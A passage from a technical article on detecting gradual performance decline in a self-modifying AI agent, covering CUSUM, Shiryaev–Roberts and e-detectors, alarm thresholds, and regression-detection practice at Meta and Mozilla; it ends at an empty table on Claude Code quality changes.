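where log is the natural logarithm and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. D is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation once the change has happened, or in plainer terms the amount of evidence that arrives each day. For a drop of δ standard errors, it is δ²/2. The numerator is the amount of evidence the detector has to collect before an alarm.

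For a one-sigma drop, D is 0.5 and the formula gives 6.84/0.5 = 13.7 days. The table gives 10.4 days because the formula leaves out a constant that still matters at this scale. The formula is much better at predicting how the delay differs between settings. Raising h from 4 to 5 raises the average run length from 335 to 931 days, which should add log(931/335)/0.5 = 2.0 days of delay. In SAS's table, the delay rises from 8.38 to 10.38 days.

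Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about 4.6 days to the delay for a one-sigma drop, whatever the starting point. The size of the drop affects the delay far more, because D depends on its square. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, illustrates CUSUM with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which is hard to see in the raw data but makes the detector's statistic drift upwards. One kept change in the running example shifts the daily score by almost exactly this much. D is then 0.005 and the formula gives a delay of almost 1,400 days, so a false alarm would probably come first. The monitor can detect the agent's decline only because the losses from many changes accumulate.

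### The running example

The agent loses 0.1 points a day, which is a slope of s = 0.1/0.95 = 0.105 standard errors a day. On day t, the average standardised decline is s × t. While this is less than k, the sum does not tend to rise. This first phase lasts k/s days.

In the second phase, the sum grows faster every day. After u more days, the excess over k is s × u, and the excesses so far add up to about su²/2. The sum reaches h when su²/2 = h, so the second phase lasts √(2h/s) days. Together,

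delay ≈ k/s + √(2h/s)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this is 4.7 + 9.7, or about 15 days. By then the agent has lost about 1.5 points. The single-day comparison of two versions described earlier detects a loss only when it reaches about 4 points, because it uses only one day of data.

Noise makes the formula inexact, since a few unlucky days can set off the alarm early. The next table compares the formula with published run lengths for steady declines, as quoted by Knoth. The detector has k = 0.5 and h = 5.62, which gives an average run length of about 1,730 days when there is no decline.

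| Decline per day (standard errors) | Decline per day (points) | Formula (days) | Published average (days) | Loss at alarm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00095 | 606 | 275 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 84 | 62 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The formula works well for declines as fast as the one in the running example but badly for much slower ones. With the lower threshold of 5, the true average for the agent is probably about 14 days. The last column is partly reassuring because, although a slower decline takes longer to detect, the agent loses less before the alarm.

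Quadrupling the evaluation to 4,000 tasks a day halves the standard error and doubles the slope to 0.21. The formula then gives 9.3 days and a loss of 0.9 points, only about half a point less than before.

All these figures assume that the operator knows the starting success rate exactly. If the true rate was 89.5% when monitoring began but the operator entered 90%, the detector would register a permanent drop of about half a standard error. By SAS's table, it would raise a false alarm about every 38 days. A single day's estimate of the starting rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so the operator needs weeks of earlier runs to estimate that rate accurately.

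Updating the baseline continually is worse, because bio-creep then occurs in the monitor, as it did in the acceptance test. If the operator compares each day with the average of the previous seven, the baseline falls along with the agent's performance and the gap stays at 0.4 points, or 0.42 standard errors. Because this is less than k, the sum does not build up, and an alarm requires a chance run of low scores. That would take roughly eight weeks, during which the agent would lose more than 5 points.

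CUSUM works better on the daily difference between the current version and a fixed reference version, because the operator then doesn't have to estimate a starting rate. The delay rises to about 18 days with independent samples (a standard error of 1.34 points) but falls to about 13 days with the paired tasks described earlier (0.77 points).

### Why slow decline needs more than the classical theory

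The optimality results apply to a system that jumps from one steady state to another, but the agent has no second steady state. The evidence on day t is about (st)²/2, which is 0.006 on the first day, 0.14 on the fifth and 1.25 on the fifteenth. A detector tuned to any one size of drop is too insensitive at first and later gives too little weight to the days with the strongest evidence. Moustakides's theorem therefore does not establish which detector is best for this decline.

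*A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) describes another difficulty, which affects detectors that estimate the new state while they look for the change. During a gradual change, that estimate mixes data from different stages of the decline, so the comparison with the old state is weaker and the alarm may come late or never. The paper also states that earlier work had ignored the online detection of gradual change, which is too strong, because the tables Knoth quotes for charts under steady drift go back to 1991. However, the studies behind those tables mostly measured how existing charts perform under drift, and did not derive the best detector for it.

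Liang and colleagues extended the theory itself. They replace the constant D with a growth function g(n), the total evidence expected in the first n observations after the change. The shortest possible delay is then approximately the n at which

g(n) = log(average run length)

For a sudden change, g(n) is n × D, which gives the earlier formula. For a steady slope, adding up (st)²/2 gives about s²n³/6, so the delay is

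n ≈ (6 × log(average run length) / s²)^(1/3)

This comes to about 15 days for the running example, about the same as for the ordinary CUSUM. Both figures are approximations, so they don't show which detector is faster, but they suggest that a detector designed for this exact slope would gain little. Knoth's tables support this. With k at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and the same average run length, CUSUM takes 15.4, 14.7 and 14.2 days to detect a slope of 0.1. The choice of k matters more at a slope of 0.01, where the delays are 57, 62 and 69 days.

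A detector designed for a slope multiplies the likelihood ratios for a growing loss. The expected loss today depends on when the decline began, so each possible starting day gives a different ratio for today's result. The detector therefore can't use the simple CUSUM update and has to keep a separate product for every starting day. To limit the computation, Liang and colleagues consider only starting days within a recent window, and prove that the detector still achieves the shortest possible delay as the false alarm rate approaches zero. If the slope is unknown, a second version also searches for the slope that best fits the data. They demonstrated the method on pandemic monitoring, where infections grow roughly exponentially at the start of a wave.

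The theory also covers declines that fade. An agent might repair some of the damage it does, so the daily evidence of decline shrinks over time. If it shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of days, the total grows fast enough for reliable detection. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only as the logarithm of n, and detectors perform very poorly. An operator could then wait a long time without learning whether the agent had declined, although the remaining loss would also be small.

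### Longer windows and several detectors

Averaging over several days is a simpler way to find a slow decline. A longer window reduces noise but includes older days on which the agent was still better. Suppose the alarm limit is three standard errors of the average. The expected loss then reaches the limit after 29 days with a one-day window, 14 days with a ten-day window, and 21 days with a 60-day window. The best length depends on how fast the agent is declining, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

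An exponentially weighted moving average is a smoother version of the same idea. Each day, it keeps most of the old average and mixes in a fixed share of the new result. Knoth quotes a comparison of two-sided charts with the same average run length, 465 days. An average that gives the newest day a weight of 13% took 13.1 days to detect a slope of 0.1, compared with 19.1 for the Shewhart chart. For a slope of 0.01, it took 54 days, compared with 96. In the running example, accumulating evidence therefore reveals the decline about six days sooner, which prevents a further loss of about 0.6 points. It saves more time when the decline is slower.

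Shiryaev–Roberts also does well here. In Knoth's simulations, a version with an average run length of 500 took 12.6 days to detect a slope of 0.1. Interpolating between the published values suggests that a CUSUM with the same average run length would take about a day longer.

An operator can run several detectors side by side to catch both sudden and slow declines. In SAS's tables, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 finds a drop of half a standard error in 29 days and a drop of two standard errors in 5.2. One with k = 1 and h = 2.5 takes 68 days to find the small drop but only 3.3 to find the large one. When there is no decline, the two run for a similar time before a false alarm, on average 737 and 716 days. Their false alarms add up when they run together, so each needs a higher threshold than it would alone. This adds little delay, because delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between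 false alarms. If three detectors each get a third of the permitted false alarms, each needs log 3, or about 1.1, more units of evidence to raise an alarm, which takes about two more days for a one-sigma drop.

### E-detectors

The run lengths in these tables are correct only if the daily results follow the assumed distribution. Groups of related tasks and unusually hard days add noise, which can make the true average run length far shorter than the table's. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) introduced detectors whose average run length is guaranteed without an exact model of the data.

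An e-detector extends the betting interpretation of e-values to a decline that could begin on any day. Imagine that a new gambler arrives every morning with 1 unit of money and bets that the agent has got worse. The bets are fair or unfavourable if it has not. After n days, the gamblers have brought n units in total, so without a decline they are expected to hold at most n units between them. Formally, an e-detector is a non-negative process M that starts at zero and satisfies

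E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ when nothing has changed. A stopping rule decides when to stop using only the data so far.

The operator chooses a number α and raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α. The average run length is then at least 1/α. Shin and colleagues give a one-line proof. Let N be the time of the first alarm. M is at least 1/α at that moment, and its expected value there is at most E[N], so E[N] is at least 1/α. For an average run length of at least 930 days, the operator sets the threshold to 930 and needs no tables, simulations or historical data.

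For the running example, "nothing has changed" can mean that every task succeeds with a probability of at least 90%, given all earlier results. The tasks need not be equally hard or independent. A suitable bet compares 90% with a lower rate, such as 89%. This adapts an example by Shin and colleagues about a basketball team's wins and losses. Each success multiplies a gambler's money by 0.89/0.90 ≈ 0.989, and each failure multiplies it by 0.11/0.10 = 1.1. The average multiplier is 1 at a success rate of exactly 90% and below 1 at any higher rate.

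Over a day of 1,000 tasks, 900 successes multiply the money by 0.59, 890 by 1.72 and 880 by 4.98. If L is the day's multiplier, all the gamblers' money together follows the Shiryaev–Roberts update:

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

If four successive days have 900, 890, 890 and 880 successes, M is 0.59, 2.7, 6.4 and 37 after each day, respectively. If every day had 890 successes, M would pass 930 on the twelfth day.

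The CUSUM version is also a valid e-detector, but it uses only the largest of the e-processes that the Shiryaev–Roberts version adds together, so at the same threshold Shiryaev–Roberts never raises the alarm later. A threshold of 1/α is also higher than CUSUM needs. In the normal model, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 corresponds to a threshold of 148, which guarantees an average run length of at least 148, but the true average run length is 931. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev–Roberts unless the operator knows enough about normal behaviour to calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM.

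The guarantee also holds when the agent reacts to its own results. Shin and colleagues place no restrictions on how the change point arises, so an adversary could even choose it after seeing all the earlier data. An agent that uses yesterday's evaluation to decide what to modify next is a mild case of this.

### Bets on declines of unknown size

A gambler who bets on the success rate dropping to 89% will profit slowly if it drops only to 89.5%, and will bet too little if it drops to 80%. The operator can cover a range of drops by averaging several e-detectors, since the average is itself an e-detector with the same threshold. For example, the operator could split the money equally among four bets, on success rates of 89.5%, 89%, 88% and 85%. Using the highest of the four values instead of their average would break the guarantee, because the highest can exceed the average.

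Even if three of the four bets earn nothing, the fourth has to earn only four times as much as it would alone, which adds log 4, or about 1.4 units, to the evidence required. At a steady 890 successes a day, the alarm would come no later than the fourteenth day, instead of on the twelfth. The mixture also helps with a slow decline, because the bets on larger drops earn more as the loss grows and come to make up most of the total. If the range of plausible losses is unknown, Shin and colleagues add new bets over time, and the number of bets grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

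They tested the method on eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They wanted to detect an improvement in the average score difference from −1 or below to above 1, and assumed only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. They set the detector to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. This single case with a large effect shows that the method is practical but gives little information about its typical delay.

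### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee adds little delay if the bets suit the decline. For a one-sigma drop in the normal model and an average run length of about 930 days, the best CUSUM takes 10.4 days to detect the drop. A CUSUM with the guaranteed threshold of 930 has h = log 930 = 6.8, and extending SAS's table gives a delay of about 14 days. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector must fall between the two, because it is at least as fast as a CUSUM with the same threshold and, by Moustakides's theorem, its worst-case delay can't be shorter than the best CUSUM's. The guarantee therefore adds at most about four days.

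The added delay is even smaller for a steady decline. If the agent in the running example had exactly 899 successes on the first day, 898 on the second and so on, the e-detector that bets on 89% would pass 930 on day 14, the same day the ordinary CUSUM with h = 5 would raise its alarm. The mixture of four bets would raise its alarm by day 16.

A wider definition of normal behaviour can delay the alarm. The guarantee requires a success probability of at least 90% before the decline, so a week of harder tasks at 89% counts as a decline and may trigger an alarm. The operator could allow for such weeks by lowering the boundary to 89.5%, but in the running example the agent takes five days to fall that far, so the alarm would come about five days later. An e-detector can instead bet on the tasks where the current version and the reference version disagree. "Nothing has changed" then means that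 the current version wins at least half of these tasks, so a harder week that affects both versions equally does not count as a decline.

Shin and colleagues assume that performance is steady after the change when they derive their bounds on detection delay, but their guarantee about false alarms doesn't need this assumption. This section's figures for slow decline were calculated for one example, and no general theorem guarantees a similar delay for every gradual decline.

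### Extensions from 2026

An average run length says little about when false alarms occur. A detector that raised a false alarm on the first day with probability 90%, and otherwise waited 9,291 days, would also have an average run length of 930 days. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors cannot behave like this. If the threshold is b, then

P(alarm within t days) ≤ t/b

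when nothing has changed. With b at 930, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3.2%. A stronger version of the bound also holds if the operator decides when to stop monitoring in response to the data. Ramdas shows that every detector with this stronger property can be written as an e-detector with a threshold, so an operator who wants the property gives up nothing by using one.

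In Ramdas's general version, the bound can count any exposure the operator knows beforehand, such as the number of evaluations, instead of days. An operator who runs the reference version only every tenth day could then add a new gambler only on those days. The permitted number of false alarms would grow with the number of comparisons rather than the number of days.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) establishes which changes any detector can find under such a limit on early false alarms. It assumes that results are independent and have one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. Roughly, a change is detectable only if some event, defined on a fixed number of observations, is more likely after the change than under any distribution that counts as normal. For a drop from 90% to 89%, "at most 890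 successes in 1,000 tasks" is such an event. If the operator counts any rate of at least 89.5% as normal, no such event exists for a drop from 90% to 89.8%, and collecting more data will not make the drop detectable. By choosing the lowest rate that counts as normal, the operator therefore also chooses how large a permanent drop the monitor will ignore.

Some operators may want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to do this by giving later gamblers less starting money, so that the total never exceeds 1 unit. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Suppose a drop to 89% happens on day 1,000 and the permitted chance of ever having a false alarm is 5%. With the paper's suggested starting amounts, the required evidence is about 14.6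 units, compared with 6.8 for an average run length of 930 days. The delay would roughly double, and it would be longer still for later declines.

Saha and Ramdas mainly aim to detect a change when the distributions before and after it are both unknown. Their detector calculates the gamblers' total wealth against every distribution that could explain the data without a change, and uses the lowest total. An alarm means that no single unchanging distribution fits the data. The operator no longer has to specify a starting success rate, but the detector first needs a stable period to establish a baseline. Saha and Ramdas point out that a system that changes at the very start looks the same as one that was always in the later state. An agent that modifies itself from its first day may never have a stable period, so its operator would still need a stored reference version.

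## Setting the alarm threshold

Every detector described so far raises an alarm when its evidence reaches a threshold that the operator must choose. The best threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and late detection cause, how often real declines begin, and how many metrics the operator monitors.

### What a higher threshold costs

The table shows results for the CUSUM detector with k = 0.5 on the agent in the running example, which loses 0.1 points a day. The last column gives the number of user tasks that fail before the alarm because of the decline, assuming 1,000 tasks a day.

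| Threshold h | Average run length (days) | Detection delay (days) | Extra failed tasks before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 13.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 931 | 14.5 | 105 |
| 6 | 2,570 | 15.4 | 119 |
| 7 | 7,020 | 16.3 | 133 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 17.1 | 146 |

The first two run lengths come from SAS, and the others from a standard approximation that matches both SAS figures to within 1%. The delays come from the earlier formula for steady declines.

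Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays the alarm for a real decline by about a day. Suppose that a real decline begins every 200 days and that the operator repairs it as soon as the alarm sounds. Over 10,000 days, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 prevents about seven false alarms but allows about 700 more failed tasks, or 100 for each false alarm prevented. The increase is worthwhile if investigating a false alarm is worse than 100 failed tasks. The number rises to about 280 for the step from 6 to 7 and about 730 for the step from 7 to 8.

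If a false alarm takes up an engineer's working day and a failed task wastes five minutes of a user's time, a threshold between 5 and 6 is about right. If users bring 100,000 tasks a day, each day of delay does a hundred times as much damage, which justifies a much lower threshold and probably a larger daily evaluation. Rough estimates of these losses are enough, because setting the threshold one step too high adds only about 0.1 points to the agent's loss in each decline.

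### The chance of a false alarm

The time to CUSUM's first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. With an average run length of 931 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 32% within a year and 63% within 931 days.

With an e-detector, the operator can instead derive the threshold from a false-alarm probability. By the earlier bound, the chance of a false alarm by time m is at most m/A with a threshold of A. To keep that chance to at most 5% over 90 days, A has to be 90/0.05 = 1,800. For the same chance over a year, it has to be 7,300. Reaching 7,300 takes about 2.1 more units of evidence than reaching 930, or about four more days of data after a one-sigma drop. Saha and Ramdas prove that the bound also holds for their detector when the distributions are unknown.

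The bound grows with time and becomes useless once m reaches A. A detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm is slower. Saha and Ramdas show that the extra delay becomes negligible when log T is small compared with log(1/α), where T is the day of the change and α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. This condition is unlikely to hold for an agent. In the earlier example, with α at 5% and a change on day 1,000, log T is 6.9 and log(1/α) is 3.0.

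In Saha and Ramdas's setting, a detector with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm has an infinite average delay. A system that was in the later state from the first day counts as unchanged, so the detector must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on it. If the data from before a real change happen to look like data from the later state, the detector might therefore never notice the change. Even a tiny chance of this makes the average infinite, so they instead prove delay bounds that hold with high probability.

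If a person reviews each alarm, limiting how often false alarms occur is usually enough, because each one leads only to an investigation and a restart of the monitor. If an alarm triggers an automatic rollback, limiting the probability of any false alarm over a whole period makes more sense, because a mistaken rollback can do more damage.

### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often real declines begin. Suppose a real decline begins every 200 days and a single metric gives a false alarm every 930 days. Over 9,300 days, the operator gets about 46 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 82% are real. With 50 such independent metrics, the operator gets 500 false alarms, or about one every 19 days. If each real decline still triggers only one alarm, under 9% of alarms are real.

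The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. To bring the total back to one false alarm every 930 days, each of the 50 metrics needs an average run length of 46,500 days. For CUSUM, this means raising the threshold by log 50, or 3.9, to about 8.9. In the running example, the alarm then comes about three days later, and the agent loses another 0.3 points in that time.

Another remedy is to combine evidence from several metrics. Suppose five metrics with independent noise each fall by half a standard error. A CUSUM on any one metric takes 38 days to detect the drop. The average of the five has a standard error √5 times smaller, so it falls by 1.1 of its own standard errors, and a CUSUM on the average takes about 9 days. But if only one metric falls, the average hardly moves and the alarm takes about 170 days. An operator who expects both broad and narrow declines can monitor the average as well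 as the individual metrics, with a higher threshold for each.

Operators can also group alarms that have the same cause, so that one investigation can deal with all of them. Metrics calculated from the same tasks, for example, often raise alarms together. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mozilla groups performance alerts that concern the same revision of its code. In a year of data, this reduced 17,989 alerts to 3,912 groups. Grouping doesn't make the alerts more accurate, though. At least 12.5% of the groups were false, and one false group took an engineer about four working days to investigate.

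### Testing changes at Meta

The most detailed account of detecting very small losses comes from Meta. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that look for regressions, mostly changes that make software use more processor time. ServiceLab tests changes before release, and FBDetect monitors the software in use.

FrontFaaS is a platform that runs on more than half a million machines. Chow, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *ServiceLab* that a 0.01% increase in its processor use takes up more than 50 machines. The platform has about 800 regressions a year, with a median size of 0.048%. About a tenth are between 0.005% and 0.01%, and even these would together waste around 4,000 servers if nobody found them.

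ServiceLab replays recorded user requests to the old and the new version on similar machines. For FrontFaaS, it repeats each comparison 25 times by default and can detect regressions of 0.01%. It tests only the 23% of changes that seem likely to have the largest effect, and it flagged about 0.3% of those, or 5,560 changes. Developers confirmed 57% of the flagged regressions, rejected 15% and gave no clear answer on the rest, so about 79% of those with a clear answer were real. ServiceLab missed 2,038 changes that FBDetect later identified as regressions. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate that it misses 32% of regressions, but this estimate leaves out those that neither system found.

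ServiceLab's results are also good evidence that small losses add up. Over five years, the confirmed regressions smaller than 1% totaled 545% of FrontFaaS's processor use, equivalent to more than two million machines. The loss would have been this large only if nobody had found and fixed these regressions in some other way.

No single statistical test worked well for every service, so ServiceLab can choose from seven combinations of a test and a way of preparing the data. It bases the choice on two kinds of experiment. An A/A test compares a version with itself, so any alarm is false. The other kind adds a known slowdown to one side and checks whether the test finds it. Over 90 days, more than half of the services that used this automatic selection switched methods at least once.

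The A/A tests also showed how misleading a nominal error rate can be. Wang and colleagues examined 6,783 metrics over two months and counted every statistically significant difference as a false alarm. The median metric had a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, but a tenth of the metrics had rates of 40% or more.

### Monitoring software in use

FBDetect monitors about 800,000 series of measurements and can detect regressions as small as 0.005%. It cannot repeat an experiment under controlled conditions, so it reduces noise by measuring each subroutine (a named piece of a program) separately. Suppose a subroutine uses 0.1% of a service's processor time, and a change raises the service's total by 0.005%. If the whole increase comes from that subroutine, its own use rises by 5%, which is much easier to detect.

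In a simplified model, a program consists of k subroutines that vary equally and independently. Each has 1/k of the total variance, so the smallest regression detectable in one subroutine is √k times smaller than in the whole program. Real subroutines don't vary this way, but Wang and colleagues report that FBDetect's methods reduce the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Without that reduction, collecting enough data would take weeks to years, even at Meta.

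FBDetect looks for sudden and gradual regressions separately. For sudden ones, it combines CUSUM with another algorithm to find the most likely change point, then tests whether the average differs before and after it. For gradual ones, it removes seasonal patterns, then compares the higher of two levels at the start of a period with the lower of two levels at the end, so a brief dip or spike is less likely to look like a trend. If a straight line fits the trend well, FBDetect places the change point where the trend begins.

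The gradual method still compares recent data with slightly older data. Its longest listed configuration uses 16 days of history and another 9 days for analysis. A regression that stays below the threshold in every such period could continue undetected indefinitely, as in bio-creep.

The table shows how many candidates for FrontFaaS remained after each step in one month.

| Step, in order | Sudden | Gradual |
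|---|---|---|
| Detect change points | 3,960,000 | 1,090 |
| Remove changes that went away | 10,850 | not used |
| Remove seasonal changes | 8,460 | done before detection |
| Remove changes below the size threshold | 5,150 | 1,060 |
| Merge repeat detections of the same regression | 4,600 | 114 |
| Group similar regressions quickly | 1,120 | 39 |
| Remove costs that only moved | 650 | 15 |
| Group the rest by detailed comparison | 210 | 12 |

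The first filter removes 99.7% of the sudden candidates. Wang and colleagues describe this figure as the false-positive rate of ordinary change-point detection at Meta, but nobody checked the millions of rejected candidates by hand, so it depends on the filter's rejections being correct. Most of the rejected changes are real but temporary, caused for example by server failures, maintenance or surges in traffic. The filter keeps a change if the later values look unlike anything in the recent past. It also keeps a large increase if the trend lasts and the metric hasn't recovered by the last few measurements. On two other groups of services, the same filter removed about 98% and 99% of candidates.

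The later filters remove duplicate regressions and false ones caused by measuring subroutines separately. When one subroutine slows down, every subroutine that calls it appears slower too, so FBDetect groups regressions with similar timing, names and possible causes. When a developer moves code from one subroutine to another, the second one appears slower although the total running time is the same. FBDetect therefore checks whether the total has changed for a wider group, such as all the subroutines in the same class. The final step compares regressions across metrics and time periods, which is slower but finds more duplicates.

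In a one-month evaluation, FBDetect reported 217 regressions for FrontFaaS. Developers gave a clear verdict on only 70, judging 49 real and 21 false. In 15 of the false reports, resource use had only moved from one part of the code to another. The smallest regressions were no more likely to be false than larger ones.

The number of regressions FBDetect misses is harder to estimate. FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect detected two of them, but developers didn't act in time. It had no data on the third, and neither a code nor a configuration change caused the fourth. This shows that FBDetect rarely misses regressions large enough to cause an incident, but small regressions that it missed would leave no incident record.

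FBDetect also suggests causes of a regression by ranking the changes released just before it. The most specific clue it uses is the share of the increase that comes from code a change affected. For example, if a subroutine's share of processor time rises from 9% to 14%, and 4 of those 5 points come from calls that involve modified code, the change accounts for 80% of the increase. FBDetect also compares the wording of each change's description with the details of the regression, and looks for other measurements that moved at the same time.

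FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 regressions, and in 71 cases the real cause was among its top three suggestions. Developers found the cause of only six more. Wang and colleagues then examined 61 regressions that FBDetect hadn't explained, and 28 of them had no clear single cause, most often because a new feature had involved many changes. Investigators of a slow decline may face the same difficulty, since the loss may come from dozens of changes.

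People also have to act on the alarms. Wang and colleagues found 486 changes that both systems had flagged. In 482 of these cases, developers had ignored ServiceLab's warning and released the change. The warning was right in 262 of those cases and wrong in 220. The sample includes only changes that FBDetect later flagged, so it doesn't show how often developers ignore warnings in general. But it suggests that developers who see many false alarms also dismiss real ones.

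### Comparisons of detection methods in 2026

Two studies from 2026 compared many change-point methods on software performance data. Both measured precision (P), the share of reported changes that are real, and recall (R), the share of real changes that a method reports. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

Besbes and colleagues asked eleven Mozilla engineers to mark the changes in 174 series of measurements, then compared the results of 25 methods and 15 voting schemes with the engineers' answers. Mozilla's existing method uses a t-test (a standard test for a difference between two averages) to compare 12 to 24 measurements before a revision with 12 from that revision onwards. It raises an alert if the difference exceeds both about seven standard errors and 2% of the measured value.

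| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's t-test | 99.2% | 57.7% | 0.706 |
| MongoDB's method, tuned | 76.3% | 76.0% | 0.740 |
| Binary segmentation, tuned | 74.9% | 71.1% | 0.699 |
| CUSUM, tuned | 37.0% | 33.1% | 0.313 |
| Agreement of at least 3 of 4 methods | 86.4% | 75.3% | 0.784 |
| No changes reported | 100% | 26.8% | 0.407 |

The last row shows that the scoring is generous. Besbes and colleagues count the start of each series as a change that every method finds. This avoids division by zero, but it gives even a method that reports nothing a recall of 26.8%. They also tuned the methods and chose the members of the vote on the same 174 series they used for scoring, so the advantage of voting is probably somewhat smaller on new data.

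CUSUM's poor result is consistent with the theory that it detects sudden drops as fast as possible. A reported change counted as correct only if it was within five measurements of a marked one. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about ten measurements to detect a one-sigma drop, so a typical successful alarm would count as both a false alarm and a missed change. The four methods in the vote analyse the whole series, so they can use later data to locate a past change. Their results therefore don't show how soon they would have raised an alarm.

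Mozilla's engineers seem willing to accept more false alarms to miss fewer regressions. In a survey of twelve, eleven agreed that reducing missed alerts should be a priority, but they were evenly split on whether reducing false alarms should be. They had already seen results showing that the existing method's weakness was missed regressions, which may have influenced their answers. None favoured a single new method, and most preferred a vote among several. During deployment, the team reduced the permitted distance between two methods' detections from five revisions to one, because five revisions cover about a day and a window that wide could merge two separate regressions.

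*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve methods on data from the databases MongoDB and SAP HANA and from GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages. Fourteen people with experience in performance engineering marked the changes, and the study used the 1,154 series that five of them had each examined. With default settings, the methods had an average precision of 72% and an average F1 score of 0.70. The best settings for each series raised these to 92% and 0.90. An operator can't reach that level in practice, because choosing those settings requires already knowing where the changes are.

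In some cases, settings mattered more than the choice of method. The KCPA method's precision rose from 3% with default settings to 86% with the best ones. Binary segmentation, which repeatedly splits a series at its most likely change point, did best by default, with 94% precision and 83% recall. But at Mozilla it scored slightly below the existing t-test, even after tuning. The method MongoDB uses did well in both studies, so it may be the safer starting point for similar data.

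Both studies used human judgement as the standard, and people often disagreed. Between them, Costa and colleagues' annotators marked 5,815 distinct changes, but all five agreed on only 618. Annotators were unsure about or unable to judge roughly a third of the series. Costa and colleagues therefore recommend using these methods to decide what people should look at first, rather than as a fully automatic system.

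### Seasonal patterns and correlated results

A regular pattern can look like a decline. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90.4% of weekday tasks and 89% of weekend tasks, for an average of 90%. A CUSUM that expects 90% every day rises by about 1.1 over a typical weekend, so false alarms become more frequent and cluster at the end of weekends.

FBDetect handles such patterns by splitting a series into a repeating component, a trend and leftover noise, then removing the repeating component and checking whether the regression remains. An operator can do something similar by estimating a separate normal rate for each day of the week. Eight weeks of data give each rate a standard error of 0.34 points. The data have to come from before the decline or from a fixed reference version. If the pattern affects the current version and a reference version equally, the operator can run them side by side and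 monitor the difference instead of estimating daily rates.

Results can also be correlated from one day to the next, for example because a batch of hard tasks arrives over several days. If 30% of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next, deviations last longer and add up in the CUSUM. By a rough approximation, the average run length at a threshold of 5 then falls from 931 days to about 100. Raising the threshold to about 9 restores it but delays the alarm in the running example by about three days.

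An operator can estimate the correlation from the reference version's daily results, but 90 days of data determine it only to within about ±0.2. In Costa and colleagues' data, correlation was the second-best predictor of how accurately the methods found changes in a series, after series length.

### Setting alarms with fewer measurements

Meta's precision depends on a volume of data that agent evaluations don't have. Even at Meta, FBDetect's threshold for a small billing service on 16 servers is 0.5%, a hundred times higher than for FrontFaaS. Splitting an agent's results by type of task, as in the earlier example with ten types, stops helping when there are too few tasks of each type. With a thousand types, there would be one task of each per day, and finding a loss in any of them would take weeks. Splitting doesn't help at all if the loss affects every type equally.

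The precision and recall figures from the 2026 studies don't transfer to agents either. Costa and colleagues excluded series with fewer than 50 measurements. An agent with one result a day takes 50 days to produce that many, and by then the agent in the running example has lost 5 points. Most of the methods also look for jumps between steady levels.

Mozilla's t-test has the same weakness as the moving baseline described earlier. The agent's average over any 12 days would be only 1.2 points below its average over the previous 12. That is about three standard errors, and the test requires seven, so it would almost certainly never raise an alarm, however far the agent declined.

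An operator can also test the monitor itself, as Meta does. One test is to run two copies of the reference version and count how often the monitor reports a difference between them. If false alarms come every 930 days on average, a 90-day test will probably produce none, so it reveals only a very high false-alarm rate. To check for rarer false alarms, the operator can simulate thousands of days by sampling from stored results, but these won't include shifts that affect a whole day unless the operator samples entire days or weeks at a time. The operator can also add an artificial decline to the stored results, turning one more success in 1,000 into a failure each day, and measure how long the monitor takes to detect it.

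Agents also have an advantage over software in use, because an operator can usually rerun a stored version on demand. Mozilla reruns earlier versions when its t-test finds a possible regression. It repeats the measurements and tests the revisions in between before creating an alert. An agent's operator could set the CUSUM threshold at 4 and treat each alarm as a warning. After each warning, the operator would run the reference and current versions on 4,000 fresh tasks and investigate only if the current version is significantly worse.

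If the two versions disagree on 6% of tasks, as in the earlier example, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.39 points. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level confirms a real loss of 1.35 points, the typical loss at the time of the warning, about 94% of the time. It rejects all but one in 40 false warnings, so if false warnings occur every 335 days, false investigations occur only about every 13,400 days. Each check takes 8,000 runs, about as many as the usual evaluation does in eight days. If the operator can run them all at once, false investigations are about 14 times rarer than with a CUSUM threshold of 5, and the alarm still comes at least as early.

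## Finding which changes caused the decline

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the language model.

| Change | In effect | Affected |
|---|---|---|
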